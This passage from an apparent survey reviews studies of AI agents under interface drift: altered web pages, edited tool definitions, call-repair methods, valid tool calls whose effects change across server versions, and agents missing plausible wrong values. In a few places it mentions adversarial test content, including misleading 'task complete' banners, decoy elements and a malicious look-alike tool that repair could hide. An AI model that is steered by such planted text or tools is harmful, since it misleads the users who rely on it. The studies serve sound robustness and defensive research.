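*SCAFFOLD* (2026) tests another method of storing skills against a narrower change, to the page's code alone. Each time a page on the WebArena sandbox loads, the testers shuffle identifiers and other attributes that don't affect what a visitor sees. This breaks any selector the agent has memorised. The method's score fell by 2.1 percentage points, its largest drop in three tests, while the scores of two rival methods fell by 3.6 to 4.4 points. This change would stop many scripted tests but had little effect on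 these agents, as one would expect if they reread the page before acting.

One of the other two tests added delays of up to three seconds before each action, and the other repeated the tasks a week later. Nobody redesigned the sandbox sites during that week, so the repeat did not test drift. Any drop in performance would more likely come from randomness or from changes that earlier runs had left on the sites.

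### Larger models on altered pages

TimeWarp scored no leading commercial models. Some other experiments include them, but alter pages in ways that companies mostly don't. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and changed either their appearance or their content. The appearance changes included a dark theme and a hard-to-read font. The content changes included German text, very long descriptions, and misleading text such as a banner stating that the task is complete. Seven agents attempted fifteen short tasks, in more than 10,000 runs.

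Success on individual tasks varied widely between versions of the app. Claude 4 Sonnet sent a message successfully in 20% to 75% of runs, and GPT-4o in 0% to 42%. The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, went from 63% on one version to 4% on another. Kimi-VL did worst with German text and with descriptions written to mislead it, so this drop is weak evidence about the effect of redesigns.

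Changes in appearance alone affected some agents. UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, did worse with the dark theme, possibly because of the lower contrast, and repeated actions in loops nearly twice as often. The other agents didn't have this problem. For three of the open models, results varied more than twice as much across app versions as across repeated runs on one version. Testing such an agent on only one version would therefore make it look more reliable than it is.

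*Benchmarking MLLM-based Web Understanding* (2025) imitates routine updates more closely by adding, deleting or moving elements while keeping the page's main button in place. But its layout test checks only whether a model's summary of the page stays the same. A model could summarise a page correctly and still click the wrong control.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the kinds of change most clearly. In *StressWeb*, they tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten generated websites, running every task on a clean site and under six alterations. The agents saw both screenshots and HTML. The score is the percentage of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field.

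| Condition | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 55.0 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| Elements rotated, resized or shifted | 41.6 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Decoy elements and disguised code | 51.5 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| 35% of actions fail at random | 47.7 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 51.3 | 54.0 |
| Pop-ups | 42.3 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 49.0 | 50.3 |
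| Some clicks must be double clicks, with a notice | 39.0 | 31.6 | 29.0 | 39.4 | 38.3 |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, no notice | 28.9 | 25.4 | 23.4 | 28.9 | 33.7 |

Across all eight models, changes to the code lowered scores by 2 to 6 points, and changes to the layout lowered them by 4 to 13. Scores fell far more when a control looked the same but worked differently. They fell by 19 to 32 points when some buttons needed a double click and the page had no notice about it. Adding a written notice raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by ten points, but most of the other models gained less. Bai and colleagues report that people passed every checkpoint under every condition.

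The size of these losses depends on the testers' choices. Real redesigns seldom rotate text or require double clicks, and milder versions of these changes would presumably cause smaller losses. The testers also limited the agents to 100 steps. People needed about seven steps on the clean sites and 7.7 when some buttons required an unannounced double click. With the double clicks, the agents averaged between 82 and 98 steps, so many of them probably ran out of steps while still trying single clicks.

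## Controlled experiments with changed tool definitions

Changes to tools are easier to isolate than changes to web pages, because a tool reaches the model as a short piece of text. Testers can edit that text without changing the service behind it, then give the model the same task again. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define an interface as *I* = (*d*, *s*, *C*), where *d* is the description, *s* the schema and *C* the set of candidate tools. They edited each one separately, and then all three together.

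### Three edits to one tool

Suppose some friends agree in a group chat to have dinner for six at the restaurant Luna at 19:30, and an assistant has to make the reservation. The table shows an invented booking tool and one edit of each kind.

| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Original | `book_table`, "Reserves a table at a restaurant", with the required fields `restaurant`, `time` and `people` |
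| Description edited | The same tool and fields, but the description now contains an old sample call that gives the number of guests as `covers` |
| Schema edited | `people` becomes `party_size` |
| Candidate set edited | `book_table` as before, plus a new tool, `hold_table`, "Holds a restaurant table for your group" |

In all four versions, the booking service works the same way, `book_table` is the right tool, and a correct call must contain Luna, 19:30 and 6. After the schema edit, the scorer checks for the 6 under `party_size`. The researchers also tried promotional wording in the description and a different parameter order.

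A model *M* takes the dialogue *x* and the interface *I* and outputs a call *y* = *M*(*x*, *I*). After an edit Δ to the interface, it outputs *M*(*x*, Δ(*I*)) instead. The effect of the edit is the difference in accuracy between these two sets of calls over the same dialogues.

### The cost of each edit

The researchers measured the separate effects by testing Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 300 dialogues from DICE-BENCH. In this benchmark, several people talk and the details needed for a tool call are scattered through the conversation.

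| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.760 | 0.747 | 1.3 |
| Schema only | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.7 |
| One look-alike tool added | 0.757 | 0.710 | 4.7 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 5.0 |

The new description lowered the score by four dialogues out of 300, and the renamed parameters lowered it by two. Both drops are too small to distinguish from noise, because the "before" score varies by a point between runs of the same unedited test. The added tool lowered the score by 14 dialogues, nearly as much as all the edits together.

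Renaming a field does little harm here because the new name is in the model's prompt, and the model only has to copy it. The model also had no earlier calls to imitate. An agent whose history is full of calls with `people` would be more likely to use the old name.

Each of the 300 tasks originally offered exactly one tool, so the model couldn't pick the wrong one until a second was added. The 4.7-point loss therefore measures the effect of going from one tool to two, and an agent that already has forty tools might lose much less from a forty-first.

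Using a single tool may also have made the description edits look safer than they are, because wording can't affect which tool a model chooses when there is only one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), in which Faghih and colleagues found that small edits to descriptions can greatly change which tool a model prefers.

In the main DICE-BENCH run, with all the edits applied, Qwen3.5-9B failed 22 dialogues that it had handled correctly before. Its call was invalid or incomplete in 20 of them and contained a wrong value in the other two. None of the 22 was a complete, valid call to the look-alike tool. Adding that tool seems to have led the model to leave out the tool's name or a required field more often than to book through the wrong service.

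Strict scoring also makes the results less certain. The accuracy of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, another open model, rose from 0.740 to 0.777 after the edits, but 15 of its 23 apparent gains came from formatting differences that had made the scorer reject the original call.

### Repairing a call once

The repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, works on the finished call and needs no retraining. It has four steps:

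1. A program checks the call against the current tool list. It looks at the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. A valid call goes through unchanged.
2. If the call breaks the schema, the program writes an error report. For the renamed booking tool, this might state that `party_size` is missing.
3. If the call has no tool name, the model sees the available tools again and writes a new call that names one.
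4. If the call still needs repair, the model receives the dialogue, a short card with the tool's current fields, the faulty call and the error report. It then rewrites the call once. Where the model's provider allows it, the program forces the model to use the tool already chosen.

In an earlier run without step 3, the repair had no tool to work on in 35 of the DICE-BENCH dialogues. Adding the step reduced that number to 15 and raised accuracy after repair from 0.780 to 0.813.

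The researchers also tested the method on 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which covers many different APIs. They made these edits harsher, with three look-alike tools instead of one. The table's last column counts only calls that were correct before the edits and wrong after them.

| Model | Benchmark | After the edits | After repair | Drift failures recovered |
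|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | DICE-BENCH | 0.717 | 0.813 | 19 of 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | BFCL | 0.580 | 0.805 | 33 of 45 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | BFCL | 0.635 | 0.845 | 33 of 38 |
| Llama-4-Scout | BFCL | 0.635 | 0.665 | 1 of 11 |

A second attempt could help even without an error report, so the researchers compared the full repair method with two simpler ones in separate runs on Qwen3.5-9B. Repeating the same prompt raised accuracy only from 0.713 to 0.727 on DICE-BENCH and from 0.590 to 0.610 on BFCL. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tool names raised it to 0.753 and 0.625. The full repair method reached 0.813 and 0.795, so most of its benefit comes from the detail in the error report and the focus on one tool.

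Only part of the 22-point rise in accuracy on BFCL was recovery from interface changes, because the repair also fixed failures that predated the tool edits. These made up 12 of the 45 fixes on BFCL and 10 of the 29 fixed dialogues on DICE-BENCH. The repair broke no call that had been correct before the edits.

The method did badly with Llama-4-Scout, Meta's 2025 open model, because the model often left out the tool's name and failed to supply one when asked again. This left the repair with no tool to work on in 43 of the 200 examples. GPT-4o-mini needed little repair, since its accuracy on BFCL fell only from 0.865 to 0.840 under the same harsh edits. Repair brought it back to 0.860, a gain that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly small model, so a current one would probably lose even less on single calls.

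Repair uses extra tokens and time only when a call fails the check. On DICE-BENCH, the program repaired 16% of the calls and used 33% more tokens, because each repair took about twice as many tokens as an ordinary call. On BFCL, it repaired 32% of the calls and used 47% more tokens. In a later run that recorded timings, the expected delay was about 3.5 seconds per request.

Putting the card with the tool's current fields into the first prompt, without making any repairs, may work nearly as well. Accuracy on the edited BFCL tools was 0.810 with this method, against 0.640 without the card. The researchers treat 0.810 as an upper limit because it comes from runs that gave the repair step the correct tool.

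An operator should also be careful about which tools the repair step can see. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that the repair method could hide an attack in which someone adds a malicious look-alike tool, and recommend checking where new tools come from.

### Formal schemas and small budgets

Several other studies vary the tool text or the tool list. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) covers toolkit changes alongside other perturbations, so it is not limited to drift. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites ToolDriftBench, a 2026 benchmark by Paidi and Bonagiri that adds, renames and deprecates tools, revises their parameter schemas, and measures how far task success falls. The benchmark focuses on stale indexes, which are out-of-date versions of the saved catalogue that an agent searches to find a tool.

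In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested the format of tool definitions rather than changes to them. They wrote one exact set of rules for each tool and generated three versions with the same content: ordinary prose, a JSON Schema, and a JSON Schema with detailed error messages for each field. The agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to diagnose faults in a small simulated software system, using tools that searched logs or ran tests.

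The schemas reduced the number of calls that broke a tool's rules. They did not reduce valid but unhelpful calls, such as a search of the wrong log, and the agent solved no tasks under any of the three conditions. Sigdel and Baral used a single model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than anything a company would use for this work, so its failure to solve any tasks shows little about agents in general. The difference between the two kinds of error is more useful, because it shows that formal definitions and error messages help a model write valid calls but don't ensure that those calls help complete the task.

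The step limit also matters for drift, because an agent with three steps loses one of them to each rejected call. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), a benchmark by the same researchers, is built around this problem. It lists interface drift among the common reasons that tool-using agents fail, and it injects repeatable faults into simulated tools while limiting the agent's steps, calls and retries.

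### Stronger models on longer tasks

Liu and colleagues found that these changes still hurt better models in tasks that need several calls, although GPT-4o-mini's small loss suggests that such models might be little affected. Their benchmark has 201 tasks on 123 MCP servers. An average task gives the agent about 26 tools and takes more than four calls.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the servers' source code, making one kind of edit per round and keeping the original functions. The edits included new tools, merged tools, optional parameters and rewritten descriptions, all modelled on the version histories the researchers had collected. A second model tested the edited tools. The agents then attempted each task on the original servers, on the servers after three rounds of edits, and on the servers after five. A language model scored how fully they completed each task, from 1 to 10.

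| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −14% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +1% |

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 started with similar scores, but Opus's score fell much less than the other two. Its drop of 0.38 is only slightly larger than the typical variation between repeated evaluations of the same model. The score of Qwen3.5-9B, the model that Chattopadhyay and colleagues relied on, hardly changed because it was already failing most of these tasks.

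The agents had no stored calls or notes from the original servers, so reliance on the old definitions can't explain much of the loss. The edited tool lists were harder to use for these tasks. The choice of tasks also favours the original servers, because the researchers kept only tasks that scored at least 9 out of 10 for solvability with the original tools and passed a trial with an agent. Some loss would therefore be likely after almost any edit, even one that made the tools better for other purposes.

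New tools lowered scores the most here too. The table shows the estimated effect of six of the 11 kinds of edit on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Edit | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Add a tool | −0.96 |
| Add a tool and revise the descriptions of related ones | −0.90 |
| Rewrite a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Remove a tool and move its function into another | −0.13 |
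| Remove unneeded parameters | +0.08 |
| Replace a tool with an updated version | +0.10 |

These estimates are rough because a server could undergo several kinds of edit, and the researchers divided the change in score equally among them. Even so, the effect of rewritten descriptions was much larger than the 1.3 points that Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured, probably because Liu and colleagues' agents chose from many tools and had to plan a sequence of calls, so a sentence in one description could change the whole plan.

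In one of their cases, the task was to check morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. In the original version, the agent asked the ticket tool for all trains between the two cities. In the edited version, the description of one field also included a remark that another tool could supply station codes. The agent then looked up the codes and searched between one station in each city, which left out trains from other stations. Its score fell from 10 to 5.

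A validator would have accepted that search. In general, invalid calls and poor tool choices increased little after the edits, while errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%. Validation and repair would probably recover little of this loss, because validation detects only calls that break a schema.

To test whether real changes have the same effect, Liu and colleagues ran 86 of the tasks on 50 past versions of the servers. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the past ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.33 and 6.47, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.40 and 7.10. The researchers take this as confirmation that real changes do have the same effect. But the agents did worse on the older servers, which may lack a tool or parameter that a task written for the current version needs. The results therefore confirm that a task suits the version it was written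 for, but they don't show whether agents get worse as servers develop.

### Finding the right tool in a changing catalogue

*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a much larger set of tools, which the agent has to search through. The benchmark has 1,588 tasks in 42 subject areas, and a language model plays the user. The tools go through six versions. From one version to the next, a tool may get a new name or new parameters, split into several tools, or merge with others. The old tool sometimes remains beside its replacement and sometimes disappears. Some descriptions are deliberately incomplete or out of date. A task counts as solved if the agent makes every required change to the service's database, even if it also makes others.

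No system solved half of the tasks. GPT-5.5 running inside Codex, OpenAI's agent program, did best at 42.3%, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash at 41.7%. GPT-5.5 in the standard setup solved 31.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 30.0%. These are average scores on a difficult benchmark, and they don't measure how much the changes lowered the scores.

The agents usually found the tools they needed but also selected many others. In its final selection, GPT-5.5 in Codex included 90% of the tools on the most efficient route, but only about one in five of the tools it selected was on that route.

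To find out how much this clutter mattered, the researchers gave another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, shorter and shorter tool lists. They first removed tools from other subject areas, then kept only tools that some version of the task had used, and finally kept only the relevant tools that worked in the current version. Success rose at each stage. It did not improve further when they also gave the model the best sequence of calls. This means the model could plan well enough once it had the right tools, although it still made mistakes in using them.

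This fits the two other experiments, in which extra tools hurt agents' performance. If the restaurant service split `book_table` into `check_tables` and `confirm_table` but left the old tool running, an agent would see three plausible tools and could easily confirm a table without checking that it was free.

### Saved skills when the tools change

An agent that has booked many dinners may have saved a skill for booking them. Qiao and colleagues tested four existing methods that automatically generate such skills from an agent's experience. All four beat an agent without skills on the first version of the tools, but AutoSkill, one of the four, did worse than the agent without skills on the third and fifth versions.

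The difference was clearest on tasks whose shortest route had become longer. On these tasks, at the third version, AutoSkill and another method, EvoSkill, scored zero on a measure that combines success with efficiency, while the agent without skills scored 11.11%. One perfect result in nine would give that score, so there may have been very few tasks.

Qiao and colleagues then built their own system, STEWARD, which keeps skills at three levels: a plan for a whole task, such as arranging a dinner; a skill for each operation within it, such as booking the table; and notes on how to call each tool. Every skill is linked to the tools it needs. If `book_table` disappears, STEWARD marks the skills that depend on it as inactive and stops offering them to the agent, but keeps them in case the tool comes back. It also adds or revises skills using tasks the agent has solved with the new tools.

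The researchers started from one library and compared three ways of looking after it from the second version onwards:

| Treatment of the library | Tasks solved, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.5 | Tokens spent on upkeep per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 33.9% | 39.6% | None |
| Rebuild it for every version | 34.6% | 39.0% | 1.27 million and 1.45 million |
| Edit only what changed | 36.8% | 40.8% | 0.77 million and 1.01 million |

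Editing only what changed gave the best results and cost less than rebuilding. But the differences were small, and with 397 test tasks per version, a gap of about one point for GPT-5.5 could be chance. An unchanged library did nearly as well, probably in part because the benchmark often keeps an old tool alongside its replacement, so many old procedures still work. An unchanged library should do worse on services that retire their old endpoints.

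This kind of upkeep also needs solved tasks. STEWARD learns from runs that a program has checked against the database. A company could collect such runs on a test copy of its own services. This would be much harder for an agent that uses other companies' live services, because any booking it made for practice would be real.

*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) argues that a change matters only if it breaks an assumption the skill depends on. If the booking skill relies on a limit of eight guests, a new limit of six matters, but a new restaurant name in the service's sample text doesn't. The paper's benchmark, DriftBench, contains 174 constructed changes that break a skill and 107 real ones. To test for false alarms, it also includes 49 pairs in which nothing changed, along with pairs in which some text or value changed harmlessly. A system that flagged every edit would find every broken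 skill, but it would also flag the harmless changes.

Stored experience can still help after a change. When Liu and colleagues added a memory to GPT-5.4 on the servers with five rounds of edits, its score rose from 6.24 to 6.71, a larger gain than from adding a planning step (6.52) or a step for reflecting on mistakes (6.60). But memory recovered only about half of the one point GPT-5.4 had lost.

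### Rewriting the documentation

An operator can correct the tool descriptions that an agent reads instead of correcting its saved skills. *Beyond Static Toolsets* (Wu, Meij and Yilmaz, 2026), which Chen and colleagues cite, has agents revise these descriptions as tools are added, changed or deprecated. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) reports that better descriptions can make agents substantially more reliable, especially when they have many tools to choose from.

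Rewriting a tool's description also changes the interface, though, and can do harm. The description edits in Liu and colleagues' experiment were meant to make the tools clearer, but they were among the most damaging changes. The remark about station codes was true and helpful in isolation. An operator who lets a model rewrite descriptions should therefore run the agent's usual tasks before and after the rewrite, and keep the old text if the results get worse.

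The card that Chattopadhyay and colleagues put in the prompt is a more limited kind of rewriting. A program, not a model, builds it from the tool's current definition, so its field names always match the schema. But the card contains only what the provider has published. If the restaurant's service began using `time` for when the table must be free again, without updating the definition, the card would not change.

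## Calls that are accepted but do the wrong thing

Suppose the restaurant's service changes `time` to mean when the table must be free again. The assistant sends Luna, 19:30 and a party of six, as before. The name, fields and types all match the schema, so the call passes validation and the service accepts it. But the service now books the table until 19:30, which is when the friends arrive.

The agent gets no error to react to in a silent failure like this, and the methods that repair malformed calls never start.

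### One call, two server versions

An MCP call contains only a tool's name and its arguments, with no record of the tool list the model read. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies what happens when the server changes after the model writes a call but before the call runs.

Their main example is GitHub's MCP server, whose tool `create_repository` has an optional field, `private`. If a call omits the field, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository, but version 1.3.0 creates a public one that anyone can read. With invented times, the failure could unfold like this:

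1. At 10:00, the client fetches the tool list from a server running version 1.4.0. Under that version, omitting `private` means a private repository.
2. At 10:01, the user asks for a private repository called project-x. The model relies on the default and writes `{"name": "project-x"}`.
3. At 10:02, the client holds the call and asks the user to approve it.
4. At 10:05, the server's operator finds a fault in version 1.4.0 and goes back to 1.3.0.
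5. At 10:10, the user approves. The client sends the call unchanged, and version 1.3.0 creates a public repository.

The model read the tool list correctly, and the user approved what the call meant at the time. An upgrade can also cause the opposite mismatch. If a user wants a public repository and the model writes the call under version 1.3.0, but the call runs after the upgrade, the user gets a private one, which is less dangerous but still wrong.

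Kim and Kang produced this failure in several ways. In one test, a load balancer spread calls at random over two old and two new GitHub servers. Any call written from the new tool list that reached an old server requested a public repository. In another test, the operator's software replaced all the servers behind an unchanged address with the older version, and every waiting call then requested a public repository.

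Announcing the change didn't help either. GPT-5.6 Sol, running through OpenAI's Codex, wrote calls to an invented tool and left out the recipient. While the calls waited for permission, the server changed the default recipient and announced a new tool list. Codex kept the calls as the model had written them, and all 12 used the new default recipient.

The researchers recorded the requests locally and created no real repositories. Their tests show that ordinary operations on released software can cause the failure, but not how often it happens. Most calls run within moments of being written, so the risk is probably concentrated in calls that wait for approval or in a queue. A call saved as part of a skill may wait for months.

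### Which effects can change

Kim and Kang list four kinds of effect that can change while a call stays valid: who can see the result, where it goes, what the call gives access to, and what it modifies. The table shows the cases they reproduced, all of which come from released software except the invented tool.

| Software | The call | Effect when the model wrote it | Effect when it ran elsewhere |
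|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub server | Create a repository, `private` omitted | Private | Public |
| Azure server | Create a cloud resource, network setting omitted | Closed to the public network | Open to the public network |
| Invented tool | Send, recipient omitted | Original default recipient | New default recipient |
| Reference Git server | Compare files, with an argument that resembles a Git option | Rejected | Creates a file |
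| DBHub, a database tool | A statement that writes data, in read-only mode | Rejected | Changes the database |
| OpenClaw | List tasks, no filter | An empty list | A task from another session |

For GitHub and Azure, the tool's definition also changed between versions, so a client that compared the two definitions could notice the change. The relevant definitions of the Git and DBHub tools did not change. In both tools, the newer version had closed a security hole, and going back to the older version reopened it without any visible sign. The two OpenClaw releases behaved the same, and the effect changed because of a reconnection to another session.

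### Deciding whether a waiting call may still run

Kim and Kang propose a rule they call formation-consistent dispatch. When the model writes a call, the client saves the arguments, the tool list and the exact server version behind it. The record may also name one successor, another exact version that may run the call later. A gateway, the program that routes calls to servers, then applies the rule:

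1. If the original version still accepts calls, the call runs there.
2. If the original version has fully retired, the call may run on the successor. The record must have named that successor when the model wrote the call, and a check must have found its effects acceptable for this particular call.
3. Otherwise the gateway refuses the call. The model has to write a new one from the current tool list, and the user has to approve it again if the system requires approval.

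The gateway waits for full retirement because a call with an unknown outcome may already have taken effect. Sending the call to another version could repeat that effect.

The check in step 2 compares sets of effects. Let *C* be the effects that the approval allows, and *S* the effects that the successor could have with these arguments, according to its source code. The successor qualifies only if

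actual effects ⊆ *S* ⊆ *C*.

For `{"name": "project-x"}`, *C* allows at most a private repository. Version 1.3.0 would create a public one, so *S* falls outside *C* and the call can't run on that version. If the model had also written `"private": true`, version 1.3.0 would create a private repository and the call could run. A program verifies that *S* lies within *C*, but it is only assumed that the actual effects lie within *S*. That assumption depends on a person having correctly described how the tool's source code determines its effects.

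The researchers compared the rule with simpler policies on six approved calls. The calls were written for version 1.4.0, but that version had since been retired and only 1.3.0 could run them.

| Policy | Ran, with `private` set to true | Ran, with `private` omitted | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse every call after a version change | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
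| Allow every call after a version change | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

This confirms that the system works as its designers intended. It doesn't show how many approvals the rule would save in practice, which depends on how many waiting calls resemble the first kind.

Naming the successor in advance is the most debatable part of the rule. In a separate test, Kim and Kang certified a newer version as safe only after the model had written the call. The gateway refused that call but accepted a new one with the same content. They argue that approval can cover the particular software that will run a call, along with its settings and its access to credentials. If so, nobody should be able to widen that approval afterwards. An organisation that cares only about the effect could instead approve any future version that stays within *C*, which Kim and Kang accept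 as a different, broader policy.

The delay is small on one machine, where the record adds about 0.03 milliseconds and a final identity check adds 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds. Across three virtual machines, the rule added a median of about 10 milliseconds to calls sent one at a time. With 32 calls running at once, the system handled 63% as many calls per second as a comparable setup without the rule.

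Describing each tool is probably a greater burden. The researchers wrote descriptions for four tools and applied them to 32 official releases. The program handled 29 without changes and referred the other three, all from DBHub, to a person because the developers had moved the relevant code. A company that runs its own servers could write these descriptions, but someone whose agent uses another company's hosted service usually can't see the source code or control which version is running.

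### Repaired code that passes its check

Saved scripts have a slower version of the same problem. The software a script depends on changes, someone asks a model to repair the script, and the repaired script runs without errors but no longer does its job. Chen and colleagues tested such repairs on upgrades of Python from 3.9 to 3.12, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) from 20 to 24, and the SQLite database from 3.51 to 3.54. They tested no web APIs, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents that call online services.

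One of the changes affects Python's `sum` function. Adding 0.1 ten times used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0. The new result is more accurate, but a bookkeeping program that compares it with totals stored before the upgrade may report a discrepancy. A test that adds 2 and 3 would miss the change because both versions return 5.

Chen and colleagues wrote 73 tasks covering 60 documented changes. In each task, the model sees the old program, a description of what it must do, excerpts from the release notes and one or more typical inputs. It repairs the program by choosing among prepared pieces of code. A check then runs the repair on the visible inputs and releases or blocks it, while hidden inputs determine whether the repair is correct. Because the number of possible repairs was limited, Chen and colleagues could also run every one through each check without using a model.

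| Check before release | Share of wrong repairs released |
|---|---|
| Program runs, and its output has the right type and shape | 80% |
| Output meets the requirements on typical inputs | 41% |
| The same, plus one input written from the release note | 6.5% |
| Typical inputs, plus up to three written by a model | 7.0% |
| The same, but only inputs the model marked as needing the old output | 15.7% |

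The first figure comes from the researchers' earlier study of 33 tasks, in which the requirements on typical inputs released 36%. The rest come from the 52 affected test tasks in the new study. The second and third rows use the same requirements, so the large improvement comes from adding one input that exercises the documented change. The added input didn't cause the check to reject more correct repairs.

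GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote the inputs after seeing the release note and the requirements but not the program. The researchers also let it mark which inputs still required the old output, expecting this to prevent unfair rejections. But it tended to mark the inputs that revealed the change as no longer requiring the old output, and excluding them more than doubled the share of wrong repairs released.

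The next table shows how many wrong repairs from each model were accepted in 456 attempts. When a check blocked a repair, the model could revise it once.

| Model | No check | Typical inputs | Plus the release-note input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 45 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 182 | 98 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 111 | 71 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 97 | 49 | 7 |

The drop was statistically significant for every model except GPT-5.6-luna, which already made few mistakes. Asking each model to write its own tests first helped less, and none of those improvements was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

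The percentages depend on which repairs are available. When the researchers added more repairs to choose from, many of the new wrong options failed visibly, and the typical-input check released 28% instead of 41%. They then added wrong options designed to match the old program on typical inputs. The release-note input still let through 31 of 297 such programs. Some had a slightly wrong threshold, and others failed only in parts of the input range that the extra input didn't reach.

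Models usually write code freely, so Chen and colleagues also ran a test without the menu. Among wrong programs that ran without errors, the release-note input cut the share released from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-luna result is based on 23 wrong programs. The smaller drop may mean that a stronger model makes fewer but less obvious mistakes, which would make a single extra test less useful for the models people are most likely to use.

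A small earlier test by the same researchers is closer to web APIs. It used six tasks from APIFlow-Bench, in which a program calls a simulated service. Three repairs passed the visible check but failed the benchmark's validator. In all three, the task required the program to log in again, but the repaired program reused an old access token, which the service accepted.

### How often agents notice a wrong value

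A person might notice that a wrong value returned by a service makes no sense. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents do, using 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, and similar pairs from DeepSeek and Qwen. In most of the 1,920 trials, a program introduced one fault. When the fault was a plausible wrong value, the program changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list, or replaced a field. A change of units could have a similar effect, since the number for a weight in kilograms is 55% lower than the number for the same weight in pounds.

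| What happened | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Error after a parameter was renamed | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| No fault | 26.8% |

Agents flagged explicit errors in 91.3% of trials overall, whatever the error required them to do next, but flagged wrong values in only 58.8%. Even that figure overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. The wrong value itself accounts for only about 32 percentage points.

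The reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the matching models without extended reasoning, though the gap varied between families. Kraishan also instructed the two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was as expected, but their detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

These rates are based on another model's judgment of what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it. The judge agreed with a human on 86% of 92 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap of more than 30 points is unlikely to come from labelling errors alone. The models tested as agents are also well behind today's leading ones, which may do better.

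*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar pattern after testing five agent setups on ten scenarios for each of 12 faults. All five handled every scenario with a changed schema. On average they passed only 5.0 of ten scenarios with outdated data, 4.6 with an answer on the wrong topic, and 4.2 with an empty result. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three agents presented it as current, although the tool's reply included the year.

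The usual repairs helped with only some of these faults. With retries, the weakest agent passed ten timeout scenarios instead of three, and with all the repairs together it passed seven empty-result scenarios instead of one. It barely improved on contradictory data and wrong-topic answers, and it passed only three or four of the outdated-data scenarios whichever repair Mazumder and Lia tried. They wrote those scenarios themselves and suggest treating the results as a hypothesis.

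An agent's chance of noticing the error also depends on what it sees later. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later call may reveal the true value before the agent acts on the wrong one, reveal it afterward, or never reveal it. Two runs with the same fault and the same outcome may therefore have given the agent different chances to catch the error. For example, a shopping agent that reads a wrong price gets another chance to catch it if it opens the checkout page, but an agent asked only for the price does not.

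Services can also fail silently without changing. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 biology tools and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but the result was incomplete or misleading. It traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper, the code that turns an API into a tool for the agent. In a typical case, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as the full set. A tester who finds such a failure therefore needs to compare it with a result from the earlier version before blaming interface drift.

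### Why a schema check caught most errors in one experiment

In the main experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, a schema check could detect 20 of the 22 failures that appeared after the tool edits. The edits left the tools' functions unchanged, and most of the failures they caused were malformed calls. Chen and colleagues found that a check on type and shape let through 80% of wrong repairs, but they tested a different kind of change.

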